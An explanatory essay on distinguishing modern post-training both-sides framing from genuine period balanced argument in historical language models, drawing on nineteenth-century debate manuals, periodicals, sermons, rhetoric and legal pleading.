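# How to tell modern both-sides framing from period balanced argument in historical language models

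## Historical language models and the problem of the balanced answer

A historical language model, also called a vintage or history language model, is a text-generating AI system whose main training text all dates from before a chosen cutoff year, such as 1913 or 1930. Researchers train these models from scratch because an ordinary language model, trained on the modern web, cannot set aside what it learned about later events. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare an ordinary model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the Second World War, and they argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. A model whose main training text ends in 1913 should have no such knowledge of later events.

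Several historical models can hold a conversation. If a user asks one a disputed question, such as whether the state should abolish capital punishment, it may present the case for each side. Writers before 1913 sometimes did this. Modern chat assistants often do it too, and developers commonly use them to teach historical models to converse. The balance may therefore come from the period or from the modern assistant used in training, and a single answer seldom shows which.

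### What the models are and what they are for

Some uses of historical language models have little to do with opinion. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask whether a model can predict events after its cutoff or arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also gave their model, talkie-1930, a few examples of Python code to see whether a system trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program. It managed one-line programs and small changes to the examples.

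Other uses depend on what the model says about disputed matters. Göttlich and colleagues hope to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back to years for which no opinion survey exists. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM partly as a tool for studying the language, culture and social values of its period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. They worry, among other things, about students who ask a model what Victorians thought about a social problem and can't easily check the reply. If a model declines to take sides on capital punishment, that can change the result of a study of past opinion, though it makes no difference to the Python experiment.

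The smaller English models come mostly from independent developers. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run*, tried Trip Venturella's Mr. Chatterbox and found that its replies sounded Victorian but were seldom useful. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes TimeCapsuleLLM, a model of nineteenth-century English intended for historical interpretation. The model page *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes GPT-1900 as a starting point for experiments in physics reasoning. The training text of a related model, *GPT-1905*, stops just before Einstein's papers on relativity and the photon.

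In October 2026 two papers applied the method to other languages. Liu (2026) trained a model of Classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840*, and Kocur (2026) trained several small Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX*. Levine and colleagues had planned a much larger successor to talkie, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, for the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), on using such models to study the human mind, still listed the existing talkie among the largest.

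In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it reads.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | End of 1930 | Forecasting, invention, conversation | Levine and colleagues |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 | Period language and values, tests of reasoning | Luo and colleagues |
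| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, by version | Reconstructing period beliefs | Kocur; Göttlich and colleagues |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens, English | 1900 | Physics reasoning | Luo and colleagues; *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 136,302 documents, mainly British | 1875 | Historical interpretation | Luo and colleagues; *TimeCapsule* |
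| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 12,262 books, Classical Chinese | 1840 | Hindsight and historical language | Liu |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47 to 349 million | 3.1 billion words, Polish | 1918 | Period language and worldview | Kocur |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 28,035 British books | 1899 | Conversation from out-of-copyright text | Willison |

A cutoff year in such a table is a target, and a model's sources may thin out before it. Liu kept 1840 in the model's name but found that its sources thin out from about 1820, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the corpus end around then.

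### From continuing text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this billions of times produces a base model, which can continue a text and do little else. Given the words "Should capital punishment be abolished?", a base model might continue with another question, as in a list of debate topics, or with the opening of an essay.

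Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into one that answers requests. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example pairs of request and answer. In preference tuning, it writes several answers to the same request, a judge picks the better ones, and training makes answers of that kind more probable. The judge may be a person or another language model, called a judge model. The judge's preferences can therefore enter the model even if the judge writes none of the training text. If the judge tends to favour replies that mention both sides, the model will write more of them.

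TimeCapsuleLLM, Lüshi-1840 and the Wieszcz-XIX models only continue text. The problem of the balanced answer arises with models such as talkie-1930, whose makers then trained them to hold conversations.

### Two ways for modern material to get in

Pretraining leakage is text from after the cutoff that slips into the pretraining data. It usually starts with a wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that date a journal by the year its series began, so that volumes printed decades later passed as works from before 1913. Liu's first attempt at a Chinese corpus dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Correctly dated books can also leak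 later text, since an old book may carry a modern editor's introduction or footnotes.

Post-training is the other route, and modern material usually enters there by design. Old books contain few exchanges in which one person makes a request and another gives a helpful reply, so developers turn to modern models for examples or judgments. Venturella tried plays by Wilde and Shaw before having two modern models write practice conversations for Mr. Chatterbox. Willison thinks this dilutes the claim that nothing after 1899 went into the model. Levine and colleagues drew talkie's first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other period works, but then used a modern model as a judge. They concede that its feedback inevitably shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically. An effect on opinion was intended in one version of GPT-1900, whose developer removed strong opinions and political positions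 from the conversations used to tune it.

The two routes need different remedies. Leakage can be fixed by cleaning the corpus and pretraining again, while a fault in post-training calls for new examples or a new judge and leaves the base model unchanged. A tester can look for leaked facts by asking about events after the cutoff, but this won't detect a modern way of arranging arguments, which isn't tied to a date. A model could fail to recognise every event after 1913 and still arrange its answers as a chat assistant of 2026 would.

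Luo and colleagues test for leaked events, but they acknowledge that leaked social values from after 1913 would be hard to detect, because a tester would have to draw out particular responses and then judge them. Reluctance to decide a moral question is more like a value than a fact, so it is hard to detect for the same reason, however it entered the model.

### One question, three balanced answers

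Suppose someone asks whether capital punishment should be abolished. The three answers below were made up for illustration and don't come from period texts or models. The first imitates an essay from around 1900 whose author weighs the arguments as a judge would and then decides. It mentions Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian critic of the death penalty.

> The followers of Beccaria contend that the gallows hardens the crowd it should warn, and that a jury's error, once carried out, cannot be repaired. No humane man will make light of these objections. Yet the fear of death restrains some whom the fear of prison would not, and the public has a claim to that protection. We conclude that the law should keep the penalty for deliberate murder and strike it from every other crime.

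A debate manual of the same years might print the motion, "Resolved, That capital punishment should be abolished", above two columns.

| Affirmative | Negative |
|---|---|
| 1. The penalty does not deter; murders continue where the gallows stands. | 1. Criminals fear death above every other punishment. |
| 2. Courts err, and no court can restore a life. | 2. Appeal and pardon guard against error. |
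| 3. Juries acquit guilty men to spare them the gallows. | 3. The murderer forfeits his claim on the law's protection. |

A modern assistant might reply as follows.

> Capital punishment is a complex and deeply personal issue, and thoughtful people hold a range of views. Supporters argue that it deters serious crime and gives justice to victims. Critics point to the risk of executing an innocent person and to unequal treatment in the courts. Ultimately, the answer depends on how you weigh justice, safety and the value of human life.

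The essay, the manual and the assistant's reply all give both sides, and all include the arguments about deterrence and the fatal mistake, so two-sidedness alone does not distinguish them. Only the essay reaches a verdict, meaning a statement of which side is right or what should be done, so checking for one still leaves the manual and the assistant's reply in the same group. The manual suspends judgment because it equips a speaker to argue whichever side he is given. The assistant's reply is an example of trained both-sides framing, the habit, acquired in modern post-training, of presenting a question as one on which many perspectives exist and declining to decide it. If the essay and the manual were real, they would be examples of period balance, the weighing of opposing views in a form that writers before the cutoff used.

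A conversational historical model is unlikely to produce anything so easy to sort. Its vocabulary comes mostly from old books, whatever post-training has done to the shape of its answers. It might write something like this, again an invention:

> Many persons of judgment hold that the gallows restrains the violent; others, no less sincere, contend that it brutalises the public mind. The question is one upon which every man must consult his own conscience.

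A reader in 1913 would have understood every word in that passage. A cautious editor of the time might have written it, but so might a model with only period vocabulary that had learned from a modern judge to avoid taking sides.

A two-sided answer can be weak evidence of a modern origin. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of answers shaped by modern post-training give both sides of this question, and so do 80 per cent of answers that follow period models. If the two origins are equally likely at first, a two-sided answer raises the probability of a modern origin from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53 per cent. It would be much stronger evidence on a question that period writers almost always answered from one side. The strength of any such sign depends on how often it occurs in authentic period writing on the same question, and a reader's general impression of the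 period is a poor substitute for that figure.

A historical language model may also produce a two-sided answer by combining one-sided sources. Underwood and colleagues include a question about how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The nationalist historian Baman Das Basu, writing in 1922, gave the credit to Indians, while an official report of 1882 described Macaulay's advocacy as decisive. A model trained on both texts could merge them into a balanced paragraph that neither author would have endorsed. Even if nothing in that paragraph were modern, it would be weak evidence that anyone at the time weighed the matter that way.

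### The contamination rate

The contamination rate is the share of a model's answers whose framing comes from modern post-training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 200 questions and sets out two sides in 120 of the answers. If post-training produced the framing in 50 of those and in no other answers, the rate is 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent. Counting every two-sided answer as modern would give 60 per cent, while accepting old-fashioned wording as proof of period origin might give nearly zero. The rate excludes balance that came from pretraining leakage, though that balance is no more authentic.

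Historians need this rate before they treat a model's hesitation as evidence that people hesitated in 1913. Social scientists who put survey questions to a historical model need it too, because a habit of declining to decide would make the surveyed population look moderate. Developers can compare the rates of two versions of a model to see whether changing the judge helped. Few measurements of balance in these models have been published, so for now most users have to make their own estimate.

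Mistaking modern framing for period balance makes the past look more tolerant and less decided than it was. A historian might report that educated people in 1913 regarded hanging as a matter for the individual conscience, when the sentiment came from a judge model. The opposite mistake, taking period balance for modern framing, discards good evidence and makes people of the past look dogmatic. It can also do lasting damage if a developer concludes that the two-column answer is a modern fault and trains the model to give a verdict every time, because this removes a form that the debate manuals really used.

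## How periodicals and debating societies set out two sides

Nineteenth-century readers encountered opposing arguments in several forms besides the two-column debate manual. A reviewer might set out an opponent's case to refute it. A magazine editor might print opposing contributors, and a debating society might assign sides and take a vote at the end. These forms differ in who speaks, in what order, and who decides, if anyone does. A historical language model may have learned from all of them, so its two-sided answers can follow more than one period pattern.

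### The review essay

The leading quarterlies had party loyalties. Whigs founded the Edinburgh Review in 1802, and Tories founded the Quarterly Review in 1809 to oppose it. Their reviewers wrote anonymously and called themselves "we". A reviewer usually started from a recent book, summarised its author's case, attacked it, and finished with the view he preferred.

Thomas Babington Macaulay, the Whig historian and politician, summarized an opponent's case before answering it when he reviewed W. E. Gladstone's book on church and state for the Edinburgh Review in April 1839. He first reduced Gladstone's theory to one proposition, that spreading religious truth is among the chief ends of government. Gladstone defended it by arguing that men will use the powers of government rightly only if religion guides them. Macaulay replied that the same reasoning would oblige every association with a common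 purpose, even a trading company, to profess a faith. He then offered his own theory, that government exists primarily to protect persons and property. The review presents both sides, but it gives Gladstone's in an opponent's summary and makes Macaulay's own position clear throughout.

### Paired articles

The British Controversialist, a magazine that ran from 1850 to 1872, gave the two sides of a question to different contributors. One wrote an affirmative article and another a negative one. Further articles and replies followed in later issues, often under initials or pen-names. Each contributor was as partisan as Macaulay. The balance came from the editors, who put the articles side by side and left readers to judge.

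The balance is easy to lose when a developer turns old magazines into training text. Models train on passages of limited length, and a passage from the British Controversialist might hold only the affirmative article, or a reply without the argument it answers. A corpus can therefore contain many two-sided debates but few passages in which both sides appear.

### The signed symposium

In the autumn of 1868 James Knowles, later editor of The Nineteenth Century, hosted the poet Tennyson and the astronomer Charles Pritchard. They talked about theology and about founding a society to discuss it as freely as scientists discussed their own subjects. In an editor's note to Hutton's *The Metaphysical Society. A Reminiscence* (1885), Knowles recalls that he approached churchmen first and then "the opposition", including the biologist T. H. Huxley. The Metaphysical Society first met on 21 April 1869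 and continued to meet monthly for nearly twelve years. Houghton, Altholz and colleagues point out in *Nineteenth Century, 1877–1900* that the society, unlike most, chose members for their strong convictions and their differences from one another.

After dinner a member read a paper and the others discussed it in confidence. No one took reports, so Hutton reconstructed a typical evening, that of 10 December 1872. W. G. Ward, a Catholic philosopher, asked whether experience can prove that nature is uniform. He thought it could not, unless someone first examined every plausible report of a miracle. Huxley answered that uniformity was a working hypothesis that had never failed him, and that reports of miracles were too few and too poor to deserve a busy man's time. Father Dalgairns objected that believers do not hold God as a hypothesis. After Ruskin and the economist Walter Bagehot had spoken,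 the lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen said that the company more or less agreed with Ward's answer. He then demanded cases of miracles that competent people had examined and recorded at the time. Archbishop Manning offered one, a cure of varicose veins with water from Lourdes.

The speakers largely agreed on the question in the title and argued about a related one, so they did not divide neatly into sides for and against. Each gave his own view, and several answered an earlier speaker by name. Hutton admits that he composed most of the speeches from what he knew of the men's opinions, and that some of the men may not have been present, so his article is better evidence of how such an evening went than of what anyone said.

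These discussions gave Knowles the idea for "A Modern Symposium", a series of signed contributions to The Nineteenth Century on one question. Merz (1906), in a history of European thought, dates the first part to April 1877, in the review's second number. Stephen opened the symposium, which was about how a decline in religious belief would influence morality.

Huxley's contribution came out the next month, in The Nineteenth Century's *A Modern Symposium I*. He begins by separating social morality, which concerns the happiness of others, from personal morality, which concerns a man's own character. He argues that whether theft makes a society less happy is a question of fact, which nobody needs a theology to answer. He concedes that belief that God commands what social morality requires has enormously strengthened that morality, but adds that men have also committed every kind of social crime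 on theological grounds. He compares useful doctrines with a belief that each immoral act would bring on three months of toothache, which would improve conduct at once but is false, and so not worth preaching.

He gives his verdict near the end, opening with "For my part." He does not admit that morality is too weak to stand without dogma, and even if someone proved that it was, he would still ask for proof that the dogma was true.

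Knowles printed such verdicts without adding his own. About fifteen years later, *Morality as a Religion* described the contributors as ranging from Roman Catholics to agnostics and reaching contradictory conclusions. Someone summarising the series in a paragraph without names might write that opinions differed on whether morality needs religion. That would be accurate, but it would hide that a contributor such as Huxley had made up his mind.

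### A debate from motion to decision

Debating societies fixed the order and length of speeches. One set of rules in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout* allows the opening lecturer thirty minutes, or forty-five with the chairman's permission. Every other speaker has ten minutes and may normally speak only once. The opener then has fifteen minutes to reply, so the person who framed the question also speaks last. In many societies, the members voted after the debate.

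American college debates were more formal. In his introduction to Brookings and Ringwalt's manual *Briefs for Debate* (1896), the historian Albert Bushnell Hart described contests between two colleges, which went roughly as follows.

1. One college states the question, and the other chooses which side to take.
2. Each team studies both cases and draws up a brief, an outline of its argument with references.
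3. The first affirmative speaker explains the question and its history and states the case.
4. The first negative speaker states the opposing case and begins to attack the first.
5. Later speakers develop the arguments and answer their opponents, sometimes in separate rebuttal speeches.
6. The closing speakers select a few essential points and try to show that their side has established them.
7. Judges, preferably three, give a formal decision.

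Speakers in such a contest did not have to believe what they said. Hart warns those who must defend a cause "in which they have little heart" to still tell the truth. The decision depended on the debating as much as on the question. Hart describes a debate in which the chairman let the last affirmative speaker run twenty-two minutes over a five-minute limit. The negative side won after its last speaker laid his watch in plain view, stopped early, and gave his remaining fifty seconds to the other side.

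Hart advises choosing a question with two reasonably balanced sides and, where one side is too strong, adding conditions that weaken it. Nobody would oppose the motion that the voter ought to have protection in his right to the ballot. If the motion instead says that the federal government has a duty to provide that protection, both teams have something to argue. Hart compares this skill to that of a handicapper in foot-races. A printed debate may therefore be balanced because of how someone framed the motion, so its balance is weak evidence that opinion outside the hall was evenly divided.

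A debate could also have more than two sides. In 1911 a New Zealand newspaper report, *Writers, Warriors, Statesmen*, described a debate at the Literary and Debating Society in Shannon. The motion was that the writer had influenced mankind more than the warrior or the statesman. Two ministers and a Mr Gunning each argued for one of the three, and fourteen people spoke.

### Debates in print

The members at Shannon could have found much of their material in a book. Rowton's *The debater*, which reached a second edition in London in 1850, offered complete debates, outlines of debates and lists of questions. Excelsior Publishing House's *The Complete Debater*, a New York manual of the later nineteenth century, has almost the same description on its title page. It includes a full debate on whether the warrior, the statesman or the poet does his country most good. The speakers are identified by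 number. The first explains the question and says he will hear the others before deciding. The second supports the warrior, the third the statesman and the fourth the poet. The fifth doubts the morals of poets and also supports the warrior.

That fifth speaker cites "our own country" under Cromwell as a nation that flourished under military rule. It would be strange for a New Yorker to call England his own country, so the publisher probably took the debate from an English book. Such reprinting can put the same balanced text into a training corpus several times, under dates decades apart.

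The New York manual also contains a passage that comes close to a modern assistant's manner. In a debate on protective tariffs, the first speaker argues for protection and returns at the end to reply. He grants that both sides have been interesting, says that master minds have disagreed on the subject, and thinks people may go on arguing for years "without reaching any actual and practical solution of the question". A reader who met those sentences in a historical model's output might well suspect the influence of a modern judge. But the speaker is closing a debate politely, and he can remain undecided because he leaves the difficult task of choosing the winner to the chairman.

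Some publishers printed each side's speeches in full, as Craig did in *Pros and cons* (1897), which ends with rules for running a debating society. Brookings and Ringwalt condensed the arguments into briefs, each with an affirmative and a negative half. They started from about two hundred briefs that Harvard students had prepared over ten years and printed seventy-five, including one on capital punishment.

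In the editors' brief on the motion "that woman suffrage is desirable", the affirmative first argues from principle that good government rests on the consent of the governed, and that women who own property pay taxes without representation. It then argues from practice, citing Wyoming, Colorado and Kansas, where women already voted. The negative holds that the vote is a privilege, not a natural right, and that most women do not want it. The affirmative has already answered that last point by arguing that every reform meets opposition at first. The negative ends by arguing that voting would harm women's refining influence. The next brief follows directly, and the editors never say which side has the better case.

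They gave the same treatment to a motion that the Southern states should take the vote from Black citizens, and they listed the claim that Black people lacked virtue among the affirmative's ordinary arguments. They set out both sides evenly without the moral caution that a modern assistant often adds when it does the same.

### Pros and cons without a verdict

The English compiler John Bertram Askew went further in removing the speakers. His *Pros and Cons*, first published in 1896, is an alphabetical guide to controversies for newspaper readers and debaters, from absenteeism to workmen's insurance. In the preface, he promises to state the opposing arguments in "as fair and impartial a manner as may be possible". He sought help from people on all sides but does not name them, partly because a full list would be too long and partly because some had asked him not to.

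Each entry has numbered arguments under "Pro", followed by arguments under "Con" with matching numbers, so the third con is a reply to the third pro. The entry on compulsory voting in the 1899 edition is short enough to paraphrase in full.

| Pro | Con |
|---|---|
| 1. The vote is a trust, and in great national matters every citizen should have to record an opinion. | 1. A forced vote may well be worthless, since voting is voluntary in its essence. |
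| 2. Party wire-pullers count on disgusted voters to stay away; compulsion would defeat them and help independent candidates. | 2. A man who cannot in conscience vote for either side does far better to abstain. |
| 3. Enforcement would be simple, because each voter is already on a register. | 3. Enforcement would be very hard. |

The entry on London's water supply follows immediately. Askew does not weigh the arguments or tell readers that the answer depends on their values. He also gives no verdict in the much longer entries on vaccination and vegetarianism. Setting out both sides without a verdict is therefore an authentic period form, and a model could have learned it from period texts alone. The form also lasted up to the cutoffs of several historical models, since Askew's *Pros and cons* was in the third impression of a rewritten fifth edition in 1914.

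Even so, Askew's entries do not read much like an assistant's reply, because he states each side's points as plain facts in that side's own voice. The pro on university degrees for women calls refusing them "absurd and unjust", with no "supporters argue" in front of it. Askew uses "Some", in brackets, to mark an argument that only part of a side accepts. On the regulation of food, for instance, only some supporters distrust public opinion enough to insist on definite laws. A modern assistant more often uses "some" for the whole of a side.

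The layout is also less neutral than it looks. Askew admits that critics thought it put the pros at a serious disadvantage, since the cons always come second and can rebut them. He tried to meet this objection by including some arguments without a counterpart. For example, the ninth con on vaccination, a warning that calf lymph carries tuberculosis, has no matching pro.

A reading list at the back gives the names that the entries leave out. On liberty of speech, Askew sends readers to John Stuart Mill for the pro and to Stephen, who opened Knowles's symposium, for the con. He labels very few works "Neutral"; one is an article on party government.

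### For hearing both sides, and against sitting on the fence

Mill gave the period's best-known defence of hearing both sides in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that even if it is false, people who never contend with it will hold the true opinion by rote, without knowing the grounds for it. "He who knows only his own side of the case," he wrote, "knows little of that." He also thought that, most often, each of two conflicting opinions has part of the truth.

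Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who will supply the refutation too. Macaulay's review would fail that test, Knowles's symposium would pass it, and college debaters arguing the side they drew would fall somewhere between. Where no real opponents exist, Mill wanted people to imagine some and supply them with the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could find.

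None of this was advice to stay undecided permanently. Mill says that a person who cannot answer the other side's reasons, or does not know them, has no ground for preferring either opinion and should rationally suspend judgment. But he means this for people who have not studied the opposing case, and he expected those who had to hold better-founded convictions.

Other writers had little patience with people who would not choose. In *Middlemarch*, which Hutton remembered as newly finished at the time of Ward's paper, George Eliot introduces the landowner Mr Brooke as having "miscellaneous opinions, and uncertain vote". His habit of seeing something in every view, up to a point, is a running joke. Stephen was more severe in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), his attack on Mill. He compared people facing the great religious questions to travellers on a mountain pass in snow and mist, who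 may take the wrong path but will freeze if they stand still. "If we waver in our answer, that, too, is a choice," he wrote, and the philosopher William James ended *The Will to Believe* (1896) with the passage.

People of the period disagreed about whether it was acceptable to decline to decide. Askew's second con on compulsory voting defends the conscientious abstainer, and Stephen would have replied that abstaining settles nothing. A historical model that gives no verdict matches the practice of some people of the period, especially compilers and polite debaters, but that practice was not generally approved.

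The table compares the forms by features visible on the page. The next section covers sermons and court judgments, which differ from these forms in how they treat the verdict.

| Form | Who holds each side? | Verdict? | Who gives it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan review essay | The reviewer names the opponent but not himself | Yes | The reviewer |
| Paired articles in a magazine | Affirmative and negative contributors, often under pen-names | Yes, one for each article | Each contributor; none from the editors |
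| Signed symposium | Named contributors | Yes, often several that conflict | Each contributor; none from the editor |
| Society debate | Named members | Often | The members, by vote, or the chairman |
| College debate | Two named teams | Increasingly, by the 1890s | Judges |
| Complete debate in a manual | Numbered speakers | Sometimes | Individual speakers; the manual may leave the decision to the chairman |
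| Debate brief | "Affirmative" and "Negative", with references to named authors | No | Nobody |
| Pro and con digest | "Pro" and "Con", with names only in the reading list | No | Nobody |

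## How sermons, pleadings and judgments set out two sides

A historical language model can also learn two-sided prose from old sermons and law reports. Preachers and judges stated the opposing case, sometimes at length, even though a preacher wanted to convince his congregation and a court had to decide whether the defendant must pay. A debating society, by contrast, could end a debate undecided.

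### Objections in a sermon

John A. Broadus, who taught preaching at a Baptist seminary in South Carolina, considered debating societies useful practice for ministers. In *A Treatise on the Preparation and Delivery of Sermons* (1870), he explains that nobody in a congregation answers back and a preacher can easily mislead himself. But he adds that a preacher should as a rule never argue for what he does not believe, a condition college debaters did not have to meet.

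He advises preachers to consider first whether to mention an objection at all. Often the preacher need only prove the truth, and his hearers will forget the error. He should leave out objections that would never have troubled them and any that he cannot answer well. If he does raise one, he should treat it as coming from an honest inquirer and state it at full strength, so that a listener who shares it recognises his own difficulty. He can then answer it part by part and, where possible, turn it into evidence for his own side.

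Broadus's own examples are brief. Some people object that God would be unjust to punish those who did not know that a law was his. Broadus replies that a man who takes poison dies whether or not he knew what it was. Others argue against missions on the ground that heathens who hear the gospel and reject it will be guiltier than before. He answers that, on that principle, nobody should preach at home either. He admits that analogies such as the poison are useful mainly for defence, because they can refute an objection without proving the doctrine.

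The next passage, invented for illustration, applies the method to capital punishment. The preacher's text is Genesis 9:6, "Whoso sheddeth man's blood, by man shall his blood be shed."

> But some will say, Did not our Lord forbid us to render evil for evil? He did, and no private man may avenge himself. But the magistrate has no injury of his own to avenge; he bears the sword, as the apostle teaches, for the good of all. The objection therefore condemns the mob but not the judge.

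The objection is serious and the preacher states it fairly, but his biblical text had settled the answer before he mentioned it. Broadus wants preachers to treat Scripture as "decisive and final" where it speaks plainly. He even worries that a preacher who quotes Scripture and then argues from reason may seem to think Scripture needed help. He also says that a preacher who finds an objection convincing has a duty to change his position, but a preacher who follows the rest of Broadus's advice will do that in his study, before he preaches.

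Broadus's manual reached its forty-second edition in 1926, so ministers could still learn the method from it in the last years that talkie-1930's training text covers.

### Who has to prove what

Broadus took much of his chapter on argument from Richard Whately, an Anglican clergyman who became Archbishop of Dublin. Whately first published *Elements of Rhetoric* in 1828 and revised it many times. In the fifth edition (1836), he advises anyone entering a dispute to settle first which side has the presumption and which has the burden of proof.

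By a presumption he means "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that a position stands, whatever its probability, until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. The burden of proof falls on whoever disputes the position. When the law presumes a prisoner innocent, for example, it means only that the accuser must make out a case and the prisoner need only repel it. It does not mean that he is more likely to be innocent than guilty, or that his innocence is taken for granted, since the court would then have to release him at once.

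Whately finds presumptions in many places outside the courts. Every existing institution has one in its favour, because change is not a good in itself and the person who wants it should show cause. Any opinion that contradicts the prevailing one has a presumption against it. He compares a man with a presumption on his side to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls but still lose if they march out to fight. An innocent man who tries to prove his innocence, instead of challenging his accuser to prove the charge, may produce such thin evidence that he raises suspicion against himself.

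One presumption can also overturn another. When someone proposes lifting a legal restriction, its defenders may point to the presumption against change. The proposer can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so the defenders must show that this one is necessary.

Whately's rules would at first put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to abolish capital punishment, since it was an existing institution. An abolitionist could borrow the argument about restrictions and reply that killing a man is an evil in itself, which those who defend it must justify. Either way, one side has the presumption. On Whately's account, that side wins, at least for the present, once it has refuted the arguments against it, so a dispute has a result even when neither side proves its case. The modern assistant's reply on capital punishment presents supporters and critics but doesn't place the burden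 of proof on either side, so it gives no way to decide when the arguments look even.

Broadus rejected this part of Whately. He held that whoever makes an assertion must prove it, wherever the presumption lies. People readily believe that Nero burned Rome because of his character, but his accusers still have to prove it. Broadus also thought that Whately had treated two questions about an existing institution as one, whether it is right and whether people should keep it for now. He allowed that long use raises some presumption that an institution is right, since people probably had good reasons for setting it up, but he thought that human selfishness and folly often weaken that presumption and sometimes destroy it. He still thought it best to keep an institution until someone shows that a change would be better.

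The two men's example was infant baptism. Whately, an Anglican, thought the Church of England had only retained the practice, so anyone who denied that the early church baptised infants had to show when it began. Broadus, a Baptist, thought that whoever called the practice proper had to prove it. Each theory put the burden of proof on the other man's church. Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, calls Whately's system arbitrary and traces it to Whately's wish to justify his own religious beliefs. Whately and Broadus both assumed that one side had the burden, and disagreed only about which.

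### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Before a civil trial, the parties exchanged formal statements, called pleadings, to fix what the court had to decide. The standard account came from Henry John Stephen, an English barrister, in 1824. American lawyers were still using it at the end of the century, and the rules appear in Stephen (1901), in *Principles of Pleading in Civil Actions Under the Common-Law System*, an edition updated by James DeWitt Andrews. The plaintiff opened with a declaration of his claim. After that, each party in turn had to reply in one of three ways:

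- He could **demur**, which meant accepting the other side's facts and arguing that in law they did not entitle it to succeed.
- He could **traverse**, which meant denying a fact.
- He could **confess and avoid**, which meant admitting the facts and adding a new one that defeated their effect.

A demurrer left a question of law and a traverse a question of fact. Lehmayer's *Should Juries in Criminal Cases Be Judges of the Law and Fact* (1886) quotes Lord Mansfield's maxim that juries do not answer questions of law and judges do not answer questions of fact. Confession and avoidance kept the exchange going, because the other party then had to respond to the new fact in one of the same three ways.

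An invented dispute over a lease shows how quickly this could cut a quarrel down.

1. The landlord declares that the tenant promised under seal to repair the house and let the roof fall in.
2. The tenant admits it, but says that the landlord later released him from the promise by a deed.
3. The landlord admits signing the deed, but says that the tenant locked him in a cellar until he did.
4. The tenant denies locking him in.

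The jury now has to decide only whether the tenant locked the landlord in the cellar. Neither party can reopen the question of the roof's condition. An admission could also lose the case for a defendant. If he confessed the claim and tried to avoid it with a plea that was bad in law, the court could give judgment for the plaintiff on the confession, even after a jury had found the plea true.

Stephen describes the issue as the question the parties have "mutually selected for decision", and they could select the wrong one. In one of his examples, a bond requires payment of ten pounds ten shillings. The defendant pleads that he paid ten pounds, and the plaintiff, who should have demurred, lets the jury try whether he did. Neither verdict would show whether the defendant paid the full sum, so the court orders the parties to plead again.

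Each step in a pleading narrows the dispute, because each side has to admit or answer the other's points. A tenant who told the court only that there were many views on roofs would not have answered the claim. A list of perspectives widens the dispute instead. An assistant asked about hanging can raise deterrence, then cost, then the feelings of the victim's family, without making either side admit or answer a point.

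In practice, the narrowing was never as strict as in the invented lease. The common law forbade a party to put two answers in one plea, but from 1705 a statute let defendants enter several pleas if the court gave leave. A man sued for a debt might plead that he never owed the money, that he had paid it, and that the plaintiff had sued too late. The first two pleas contradict each other, but lawyers saw nothing odd in that, because each plea was a separate way to win and did not imply that the defendant was undecided. A model trained on such pleadings might set incompatible claims side by side on behalf of one party, and a reader could easily mistake this for balance.

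The Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875 loosened the system further. They merged England's common-law and equity courts, and new rules replaced the old sequence of pleas with a statement of claim and a defence that set out the material facts. The defendant now had to deal specifically with each allegation he did not admit, but he could put forward several defences, even inconsistent ones, without asking the court's permission. Demurrer survived until 1883, when new rules abolished it and let a party raise a point of law in his pleading. Many American states had already moved to simpler codes, as Lehman and Phelps note in *Common-Law Pleading*, though Andrews maintained that the codes kept most of the old rules of allegation. After these changes a case might go to trial on several disputed points, but the parties still had to identify them.

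### The judge who answers and decides

When a court needed time to think, it said so in the formal record. In Stephen's specimen, the judges "are not yet advised" what judgment to give, and they put it off only until a named day, when the parties are to come back and hear it.

Judgments often went through the losing side's arguments one at a time. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the company had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks. Mrs Carlill used it, caught influenza and sued. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Lindley quickly dismissed the arguments that the promise was an insurance policy and that it was a bet, then took up the company's other points.

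The company contended that the promise was a mere puff. Lindley answers that its advertisement said it had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show its sincerity. The company also argued that the promise was made to nobody in particular, and he replies that it was an offer to anyone who met the conditions. It said that Mrs Carlill never told it she accepted, but he holds that in a case of this kind using the ball was enough. Finally, it objected that she gave nothing in return, and he points out that public use of the ball would help sales and that using it three times a day was a real inconvenience. He concludes that "the defendants must perform their promise".

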